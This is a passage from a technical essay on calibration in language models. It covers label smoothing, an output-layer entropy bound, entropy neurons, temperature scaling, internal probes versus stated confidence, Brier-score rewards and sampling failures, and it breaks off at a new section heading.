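Label smoothing is not a proper scoring rule. If two tokens have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives them 54% and 36% and spreads the remaining 10% over the vocabulary. But 54 to 36 is the same ratio as 60 to 40, so this bias almost disappears on a multiple-choice exam that compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. If smoothing helps there, it is probably because it limits the gaps between logits, which stops the model from growing ever more certain about its training examples.

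Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on three collections of instructions, with and without smoothing. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

| Model | Alpaca, β = 0 | Alpaca, β = 0.1 | Tulu3, β = 0 | Tulu3, β = 0.1 | OpenHermes, β = 0 | OpenHermes, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
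| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 0.341 | 0.020 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the error in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. It also lowered the error on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in every case. (On a third test, HellaSwag, the printed figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca training are identical in every column, so one set is presumably a copying mistake.)

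The benefit was much smaller in some other models. Among three Llama 3 models, smoothing clearly helped the one with 8 billion parameters, helped the 3-billion model less and helped the 1-billion model least. All three have the same vocabulary, but their hidden sizes are 4,096, 3,072 and 2,048 respectively. The first-generation Gemma 2B, which has a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary twice as large, gained even less than the smallest Llama.

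### A lower limit on entropy

To explain this pattern, Huang and colleagues prove that the output layer sets a minimum entropy. Let $\sigma_C$ be the largest singular value of *W*, which is the most that *W* can lengthen any vector. Let $\sigma_h$ be a limit on the absolute size of each entry of the hidden state, and let ρ be the product of the two. The proof has three steps:

1. A hidden state with *D* entries no larger than $\sigma_h$ has a length of at most $\sigma_h\sqrt{D}$, so the vector of logits has a length of at most $\rho\sqrt{D}$.
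2. Among all logit vectors of that length, the one with the lowest entropy has a single high logit and gives all the other tokens the same low one.
3. The gap between the high logit and the others is then $g = \rho\sqrt{DV/(V-1)}$, which is practically $\rho\sqrt{D}$.

The entropy of that prediction is the lower limit:

$$\text{entropy} \;\geq\; \log\bigl(1 + (V-1)e^{-g}\bigr) + \frac{g\,(V-1)\,e^{-g}}{1 + (V-1)e^{-g}}$$

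For a fixed ρ, the limit rises with the vocabulary size, because more tokens each keep a little probability. It falls as the hidden size grows, because a longer logit vector allows a wider gap. Smoothing only corrects overconfidence, so Huang and colleagues conclude that there is little for it to correct in small models with large vocabularies.

Everything depends on the size of ρ. For the smallest Llama 3 model, with a vocabulary of 128,256 and a hidden size of 2,048, the formula gives these values:

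| ρ | Largest gap between logits | Highest possible top probability | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9.1 | 6% | 11.3 |
| 0.26 | 11.8 | 50% | 6.6 |
| 0.30 | 13.6 | 86% | 2.1 |
| 0.40 | 18.1 | 99.8% | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 22.6 | 99.998% | 0.0005 |
| 1.00 | 45.3 | practically 100% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

At 0.26 the limit is severe, and by 0.4 it hardly matters.

### The limit in real models

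*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) measured the singular values of three output matrices. The last column gives the ρ at which the formula still limits the top token's probability to 50%.

| Model | *V* | *D* | Largest singular value | Second largest | ρ for a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 409.66 | 107.16 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 135.43 | 22.88 | 0.30 |
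| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 21.76 | 11.44 | 0.23 |

The largest singular value may mostly reflect the mean of the rows, which has no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting that mean can't reduce the largest singular value below the original second largest, so the second column is a lower bound for $\sigma_C$.

The other factor is the size of the hidden state's entries. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports final vectors with a length of about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen2.5-7B. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the hidden size gives a typical entry size of about 2.2 for Llama and more than 5 for Qwen, and the largest entry is at least that large. These models differ from Miyashita's, but the conclusion doesn't need a close match, because the limit would affect GPT-OSS-120B only if every entry of its hidden states were smaller than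 about 0.03. With entries of size 1, the limit is around 10⁻²⁵⁸ nats.

The theorem is correct, but it can't explain the experiments. The proof uses the hidden size only in its first step, to limit the length of the hidden state. A narrow model can make up for its small hidden size with larger weights, and trained models have weights hundreds of times larger than necessary.

The results for Gemma 2 2B suggest the same conclusion. The 50% ceiling falls at almost the same ρ for this model as for the smallest Llama 3, so according to the formula, it should be equally hard for either model to become overconfident. But without smoothing, Gemma 2 2B had by far the worst calibration in the table, and it gained the most from smoothing.

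### Soft-capping

Huang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to soft-capping, a step that Gemma 2 applies to its logits before the softmax. It replaces each logit *z* with

$$c\,\tanh(z/c)$$

where *c* is 30. Small logits hardly change, and no logit can go above 30 or below −30. In their view, this lowers the minimum entropy and so lets a small model become overconfident.

At fixed weights, soft-capping makes the model less confident. For example, it reduces logits of 20 and 10 to 17.5 and 9.6, so the first token becomes 2,500 times as likely as the second instead of 22,000 times. Training can compensate by making the original logits larger, but a cap can't let the model reach a level of confidence that the uncapped layer couldn't.

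With soft-capping, adding the same amount to every logit can also change the probabilities, which it never does in an ordinary softmax. Logits of 10 and 0 differ by 9.6 after capping, while logits of 20 and 10 differ by 7.8. In a capped model, a mean shared by all the rows of *W* can therefore affect confidence, although the effect is slight for small logits.

### Other reasons why smoothing helps small models less

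The Llama pattern has simpler explanations. A model with 1 billion parameters gets many MMLU questions wrong and may spread its probability over the four letters because it hasn't learned the answer, in which case label smoothing would have little overconfidence to remove. Meta also trained the two smaller models partly on the predicted probabilities of larger ones. Those targets are already soft, so label smoothing may change less. The models also differ in depth and total size, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of hidden size.

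Fine-tuning the smallest model for many passes over the same few hundred answers takes little compute and could settle whether the output layer limits the model's confidence. If the training loss approaches zero, the layer allows predictions with probabilities close to 1.

Huang and colleagues also suggest why instruction tuning harms calibration. Of the arguments discussed here, theirs comes closest to attributing the harm to anisotropy. They use a bound on calibration error from research on models that handle images and text. The bound contains the term $D/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature is scaled to a variance of 1. This term grows as features become more correlated, and other studies have found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse.

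But after this scaling the singular values average 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and the term is at least *D*. For a hidden size of 2,048, the upper bound on the error is therefore more than 2,048, while the squared distance between two probability distributions is at most 2. Correlated features may harm calibration, but this bound doesn't provide evidence of it.

### Neurons that turn confidence down

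Research on the internals of trained models better explains how they set their confidence. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector. Just before the output layer, a normalisation step divides this vector by a measure of its size, so the resulting hidden state has roughly the same length in every context.

This gives the network an indirect way to change its confidence. Suppose the running vector has a part of length 3 that affects the logits, and the network adds a perpendicular part of length 4 in a direction that *W* maps to almost nothing. The total length rises from 3 to 5. After normalisation, the first part is 3/5 as long as it would have been, so the logits shrink by the same factor, as they would if the temperature were raised to 1.67. In the breakfast model, they go from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the probability of "toast" falls from 0.665 to 0.541.

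Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that trained models have neurons that regulate their confidence. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It multiplies a fixed output vector by its current activation and adds the result to the running vector. They looked in the last layer for neurons with large output vectors and almost no direct effect on the differences between logits, which earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. The large output vectors are puzzling because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk them unless they were useful.

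In the smallest GPT-2, the singular values of *W* drop almost to zero after about the 755th of 768. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the directions that correspond to these last few values. To test whether the neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens, then repeated the measurement with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models contain similar neurons.

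One of these neurons in GPT-2 works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right, and it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. For example, it activates after the fragment "Mes", where the model wrongly predicts "otherapy".

The effect is clearest in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. In the second half, the model's predictions become very confident because it only has to copy. When they held this neuron at its average activation from the first half, the entropy in the second half fell by up to a further 70%. The signal starts much earlier in the network. Disabling three repetition-detecting attention heads in the sixth and seventh of the model's twelve layers returned the neuron almost to its first-half activation.

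They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible default when the context gives little help.

Both mechanisms weaken the case against narrow output layers. The general level of confidence is a single number for each context, so controlling it takes only one spare direction, however large the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about a dozen spare directions, which barely affect the logits directly, even though its hidden size is one of the smaller ones in use.

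### GPT-2 without normalisation

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalisation step from the GPT-2 models. Each step divides by a number that varies with the input. They replaced that number with a constant, one step at a time, and trained the model a little after each replacement.

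In the medium-sized GPT-2, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their average raised the loss of the original model and had no effect on the altered one. The altered model was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but with an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

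The loss of three neurons probably doesn't explain all of this. Baroni and colleagues think the other layers, which now receive inputs of varying size, may also have become worse at handling uncertainty. The extra training also had an effect, since the entropy neurons mattered less even in a control model that kept its normalisation.

The largest GPT-2 failed more dramatically without normalisation. Its average loss on one collection of text rose from 2.4 to 130, although the median loss hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase came from a few sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident. Removing normalisation had removed the limit on the length of the hidden state, and so on the size of the logits.

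Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why post-training makes models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The comparison was of weights, not activations, so the same neurons could still respond differently after post-training. But the result fits Luo and colleagues' finding that when the two versions give different answers, their predictions diverge at an intermediate layer.

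### Weak directions that matter

Entropy neurons show that a direction with a tiny singular value can help with calibration, even though it looks like wasted capacity. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls the weakest 5% of directions in Llama 2's output matrix its "dark" subspace.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found that these directions also affect predictions when the normalisation factor is held fixed. In ten base models, Xu took the part of the hidden state in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replaced it with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. Replacing it moved the logits less than the random changes did, but changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on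 average.

Nearly all of a vocabulary is irrelevant in any one context. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about 0.005. The same change to two tokens with one-in-a-million probabilities gives about 0.00000001. A singular value weights all tokens equally, so it can be small for a direction that separates the two leading candidates. In Xu's models, the weakest 5% of directions accounted for several times 5% of the difference between the top two tokens.

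The results varied widely between documents. The total change in the prediction exceeded that from random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Still, in every model, deleting the weakest directions from *W* raised the loss more than deleting random ones. Compressing an output layer by dropping its smallest singular values may therefore distort the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

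### What temperature can and cannot change

An entropy neuron acts like a temperature that the network sets separately for each context, whereas a user or developer who sets the temperature usually applies one value everywhere. Mattei and Loureiro work out what a single temperature can do.

Developers normally fit the temperature by minimising log loss on examples with known answers. The loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, so a simple search finds the best value. At that value, the model's average entropy equals its log loss on those examples. Fitting a temperature therefore corrects only the average level of confidence. If the model gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so fitting on a small, easy sample can make an overconfident model even more overconfident. Developers can prevent this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

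Temperature also changes the prediction as little as possible for a given change in confidence, because the rescaled prediction is closer to the original in KL divergence than any other distribution with the same entropy as the rescaled one. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a correction multiplies the logits by a matrix, adds constants and never changes the top token for any logits, it gives the same probabilities as some temperature. A correction with separate settings for each token, like the vector map of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, must therefore change the top token for some logits.

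For whole texts, a higher temperature can reduce uncertainty. In Mattei and Loureiro's example, a model writes two binary digits. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second digit is also 1 with probability 0.51, and after a 0, it is almost certainly 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the pair has an entropy of 1.077 nats. Raising the temperature to 1/3 makes the first digit slightly less predictable, but it also makes the model write 0 first more often. Because the second digit is then almost certain, the entropy of the pair falls to 1.058 nats.

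A single temperature also fails when a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 90%, but 70% of the time when its confidence is 60%. Calibrating the 90% answers requires a temperature of about 1.6, and calibrating the 60% answers requires about 0.5. Any temperature between these leaves both groups miscalibrated, even if it makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy.

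## Testing stated confidence against what the model knows internally

Changing the temperature has little effect on a confidence the model writes out as text. If a program always takes the most likely token, the model writes the same number at every temperature. But the number comes from the output matrix, so we need to check whether the rank limit could distort it.

### Counting the tokens in "70%"

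Suppose a model writes a whole percentage from 0 to 100, and its vocabulary has a separate token for each digit. A distribution over these 101 answers has 100 free values, because the probabilities sum to 1. The model can set these values over several steps, because it computes a new hidden state after each token.

| Written so far | Possible next tokens | Free values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ten digits | 9 |
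| A digit from 1 to 9 (nine cases) | Ten digits or "%" | 90 |
| "10" | "0" or "%" | 1 |

At most 11 tokens need the right probabilities at any step, which takes 10 independent directions. A hidden size of 4,096 provides far more. Some vocabularies have a single token for each number from 0 to 100, so the model has to set all 101 probabilities in one step. That is still within the rough estimate of 167 tokens for a random output matrix of that width.

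Real digit rows are not random. In Qwen3-8B, the rows for the digits 1 to 9 have an average cosine similarity of 0.735 and an average length of 1.455, according to Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*. But the part they share raises every digit's logit equally and cancels out. Two typical digit rows still differ by a vector of length 1.06, so a hidden state that extends about 2.2 in that direction makes one digit ten times as likely as the other. The final vectors of the related Qwen2.5-7B are over 300 long. (The linear program for chosen sets of tokens can check any particular model exactly.)

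Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly. They used prompts that led a model to state high or low confidence on the same question, and computed the average difference between its internal vectors in the two cases. They then added multiples of this difference to one of the later layers while the model wrote its confidence, without changing any weights. On competition mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 64.7% without this addition and ranged from 23.1% to 99.0% with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 18.2% to 85.8%. These results show that the output matrix wasn't limiting the models to one level of confidence, though averages can't prove that every number was reachable.

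### Counts that the model encodes but does not write

Information can fail to reach the output even where the rank limit allows it. Garcia trained linear probes, small models that predict a property from a network's internal vectors, to recover counts such as the number of cats a passage mentions. In models from the Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral families, the probes recovered the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means no error. Yet when Qwen3-8B had to answer with a digit from 1 to 9, it picked the right one only 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

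The direction that encoded the count was nearly perpendicular to the digit rows of *W*, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.032. Moving the hidden state in a direction perpendicular to those rows doesn't change any digit's logit. Two random directions in 4,096-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.012, so the digit rows seem unrelated to the count.

Garcia then tried several repairs:

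| Change to Qwen3-8B | Right digit, digits only | Right digit, whole vocabulary | Right answer, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Retrain the nine digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Retrain small additions to the attention weights | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Output the probe's count directly | 98.7% | not measured | 96.0% |

(The 60.3% comes from a separate training run aimed at that test, and the 83.1% covers a mixture of counting and addition tasks.)

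Neither kind of retraining changed the hidden size or the vocabulary size. The first adjusted 36,864 numbers in *W*, and the second, which worked better, left *W* unchanged. The original failure therefore came from what the network had learned, and fixing it did not require a wider output layer.

In fact, two dimensions are enough to turn a count into the right digit. Suppose the hidden state contains the count *c* and a constant, and the row for digit *k* gives it the logit

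$$kc - \frac{k^2}{2}$$

For a count of 3, the logits of "2", "3" and "4" are 4, 4.5 and 4, so "3" is the most likely. The same holds for every digit, because the logit of digit $k$ for a count of $c$ equals $-(c-k)^2/2$ plus a term that is the same for all digits.

Garcia explains why training doesn't produce such rows. The gradient moves each digit's row towards the average hidden state of the contexts in which that digit comes next. Most of these contexts involve things such as dates and list numbers, where the count direction plays no part. To test this explanation, he fine-tuned the digit rows on different data. Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems left the cosine at about 0.01, but fine-tuning on counting problems raised it from 0.007 to 0.028 and brought accuracy to 51.5%.

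Researchers disagree about which part of the network causes the mistakes. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, also found digit rows perpendicular to the count, and restored single-digit accuracy by up to 80% across six models with a small correction to *W*. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) instead attributes the mistakes to a failure to route information correctly inside the network. Garcia's results suggest that both matter, since new digit rows fixed the forced choice but free generation also needed changes to attention. The exact gains depend on his setup, since the unmodified model's accuracy in free generation ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% with other prompts and length limits.

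### Probes that do better than the model's own confidence

Miao and Ungar trained one probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict how often the model answers a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it states. The first reached an $R^2$ of 0.55 and the second 0.85, but the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has useful information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

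The low cosine is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If two entries of a vector always rise and fall together, two probes that each read one of them are perpendicular but always agree. The correlation between the two probes' predictions would be a better measure to report. The steering results are more convincing. Reading the accuracy probe and steering the stated number to match it reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven, with the output matrix unchanged.

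The gap can also come from how confidence is scaled rather than from missing information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe on one layer of a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's written probabilities. The written probabilities ranked the forecasts just as well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the written probabilities, so their main fault was that those above 50% were too high. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on examples labelled right or wrong.

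Some probes rank answers better than the model's own probabilities. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) followed the vector that the feed-forward parts of a network build up layer by layer. They described its path with eleven measures, such as how sharply it turns and how directly it reaches its endpoint. A sparse linear probe then combined these measures with the probability of the top answer to predict whether that answer was wrong.

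They tested nine models on five sets of four-option questions, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). This is the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff, so lower is better. The probe beat the top answer's probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, it reduced the AURC from 50.5% to 28.7%.

The rank limit can't explain this improvement, because the questions again involve only four letters. The probe had other advantages. It took input from every layer and was trained on about 8,000 labelled questions for each model and task, whereas a model's ordinary training doesn't include predicting the probability that its own answer is wrong. Eusebi and colleagues also found that a probe trained on other tasks helped in only some cases, so the models don't seem to contain one general confidence signal that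 their output layers don't use.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't show that the probe is calibrated. AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't measure calibration. The probe's training also gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, which distorts its probabilities when errors are rare. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, this weighting pushes the predicted probability of error for a typical answer towards 50%. A recalibration map could correct this without changing the ranking.

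Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used internal directions to guide further training. They took pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one rewritten to be clear, and averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two. This gave one direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity. Their training method, DART, adjusts the attention weights while minimising

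$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{log loss} \;+\; \lambda\,\|\text{change in the internal vector outside the ambiguity directions}\|^2$$

Here λ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Training mostly changes the model along the ambiguity directions when it already does well on an example, and concentrates on the answer when it does badly.

They measured the results with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. On AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have several readings, the error of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.543 to 0.090. Fine-tuning the same weights without the ambiguity directions reduced it to 0.127, and with random directions to 0.136. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the ambiguity directions added a little. None of these versions changed *W*.

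These figures use the probabilities of the answer tokens. Nikas and colleagues found that stated confidence was much less well calibrated than those probabilities and usually improved less, although they counted any reply without a readable answer and confidence as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

Token probabilities can also mislead when they are taken only from the final answer. Once a model has written its reasoning, the final answer mostly repeats a conclusion already reached there, so its tokens get probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from the answer alone with scores from the whole response, using five open models and three sets of mathematics problems. The whole-response scores had a lower ECE for every model on every problem set.

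### How well current models state their confidence

Early studies of verbalized confidence gave mixed results. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking a model for a probability can produce a meaningful estimate. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that such estimates are often overconfident, though less so in more capable models, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

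ConfidenceBench tests 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts the model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, and the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

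Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a score worse than 0.1875 doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat it as a sign of that. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. No calibrated model can score worse, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 proves miscalibration, while a score of 0.20 would not. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Always stating 82.7% would have scored 0.143, so its lower score means that its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

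Models also use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Three values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. These are some of the results:

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Overall ECE |
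|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 0.15 |

The unused numbers have a simpler explanation than the bottleneck. Dai and Wang always took the most likely token, so a model that gave 95 a probability of 40% and 90 a probability of 35% would always write 95. Models also kept to round numbers when the permitted range was irregular, such as 0 to 73, which suggests they learned this habit from text.

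Rounding a confidence to the nearest 5 changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it can add at most 0.025 to a calibration error measured without bins. Most of the error comes from stated confidences that are too high. Gemini gives 68.4% of its answers a confidence of 100, but only 79% of those are right, so they contribute about 0.14 to its ECE of 0.15.

A coarser scale helped slightly. When GPT-5.2 rated its confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, its ratings captured 95% of the information that its performance on the questions implied they could, up from 92%. Dai and Wang also found improvements in all the other models, including a seventh that they added for this comparison.

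*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the overconfidence to a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence when the answer is wrong, and reports that intervening on this circuit substantially improves calibration. The intervention acts inside the network, so it too makes stated confidence more accurate without enlarging the output layer.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer whatever confidence the model states, so the model has no reason to state it accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

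$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Suppose the answer is right with probability *p*. The model then receives $1-(1-q)^2$ with probability *p* and $-q^2$ otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward for any given answer is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40.

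The reward for right answers and the Brier penalty are both necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated at 70%, would receive an average penalty of 0.21. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would bring this problem back, even with the reward for right answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50%, would then score an average of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, which is less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its penalty is suitably bounded.

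They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics problems.

| Test | ECE, reward for right answers only | ECE, with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other sets, after training on HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same, at 63.0% without the penalty and 62.1% with it. The model trained without the penalty had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that is wrong 37% of the time and always states 100% confidence would get these scores.

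The penalty didn't change the hidden size or the vocabulary size, so the size of the output layer can't have prevented the model from stating a calibrated confidence. The penalty seems to have taught the network to estimate its accuracy better as well as to report that estimate. A linear probe on the final vectors of the model trained without the penalty had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the confidences stated by the model trained with it.

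The improvement doesn't always carry over to new kinds of question. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) fixed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers in advance and trained it only to state the probability that an answer was wrong. With a Brier reward, the ECE on trivia questions fell from 42.0% to 15.7%. On grade-school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the ECE rose slightly, from 32.2% to 33.3%.

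Their own method trains the model's stated uncertainty to match an estimated probability of error instead of a right-or-wrong label. To get this estimate, they sampled several answers to each training question, measured how much the answers' embeddings differed, and converted the result into a probability with a map fitted on known answers. The model's reward was 1 minus the distance between its stated uncertainty and the estimate, with no extra reward for getting closer than 5 percentage points. The ECE fell to 7.2% on trivia and 3.2% on the mathematics questions.

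This reward works because the target is already a probability. If the target were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the same reward would encourage extreme statements. With a 30% chance of error, the expected distance between the stated uncertainty *u* and the target would be 0.3 + 0.4*u*, which is smallest at *u* = 0, so the model would do best to claim certainty. On mathematics, the two trained versions also ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs near 67%. As with the forecasting model, the poorly calibrated version had information about which answers were likely to be wrong but stated it on the wrong scale.

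*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a planned experiment to train Gemma 3 4B to match its stated confidence to the agreement between its sampled answers failed, though a later variant of the method succeeded. The paper attributes uninformative stated confidence to a readout failure rather than a lack of capacity. It cites probes with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

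### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It output A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

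The model also had strong favourites when it had no stated target. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts, and forbidding 42 moved the preference to 37. It chose 7 in 97% of attempts when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests 11 models on 15 probability distributions and also finds that they struggle to sample correctly.

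The output layer can produce a 70-30 split between A and B with a gap of only log(70/30) = 0.85 between their logits, which a hidden size of 1 can provide. For some targets, Jang and colleagues found a gap of more than 14. Reducing that to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows a maximum of 2. A temperature of 17 would also badly distort the rest of the distribution. A token whose logit is 30 below the top one would become about 17% as likely as the top token, and the vocabulary contains many such tokens.

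This failure gets worse with post-training. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the model's outputs, averaged over five targets. It was higher in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints from every training stage, it rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

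Instruction tuning clearly made the models worse samplers, though the base models were not good ones either, and it did not change the width of the output layer. Additional training in general was not the cause, since a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had read trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. Jang and colleagues also scaled the weight change from instruction tuning before adding it to the Qwen base model. The total variation was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it.

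Step-by-step reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because the model still needs a source of randomness. In an example from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model trying to draw a 1 with probability 75% decided to flip three coins and return 0 only if all three were heads. Even with fair coins, this method would have produced a 1 in 87.5% of cases, and the model made up the flips. In Jang and colleagues' tests, asking for a sampling algorithm reduced the average total variation only from 0.52 to 0.48. Descriptions of the distribution had an error of 0.03.

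The collapse affects simulated opinion surveys, in which a model answers in the role of many imaginary people. Jang and colleagues put each question to the same imaginary person 50 times, and in 57% of cases all 50 answers were identical. The total variation distance between the combined answers and real survey results was 0.46. Asking the model once for the overall distribution reduced this to 0.22. A similar collapse would make repeated sampling a poor measure of confidence, since ten identical answers might reflect post-training rather than knowledge.

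### Probability split among synonyms

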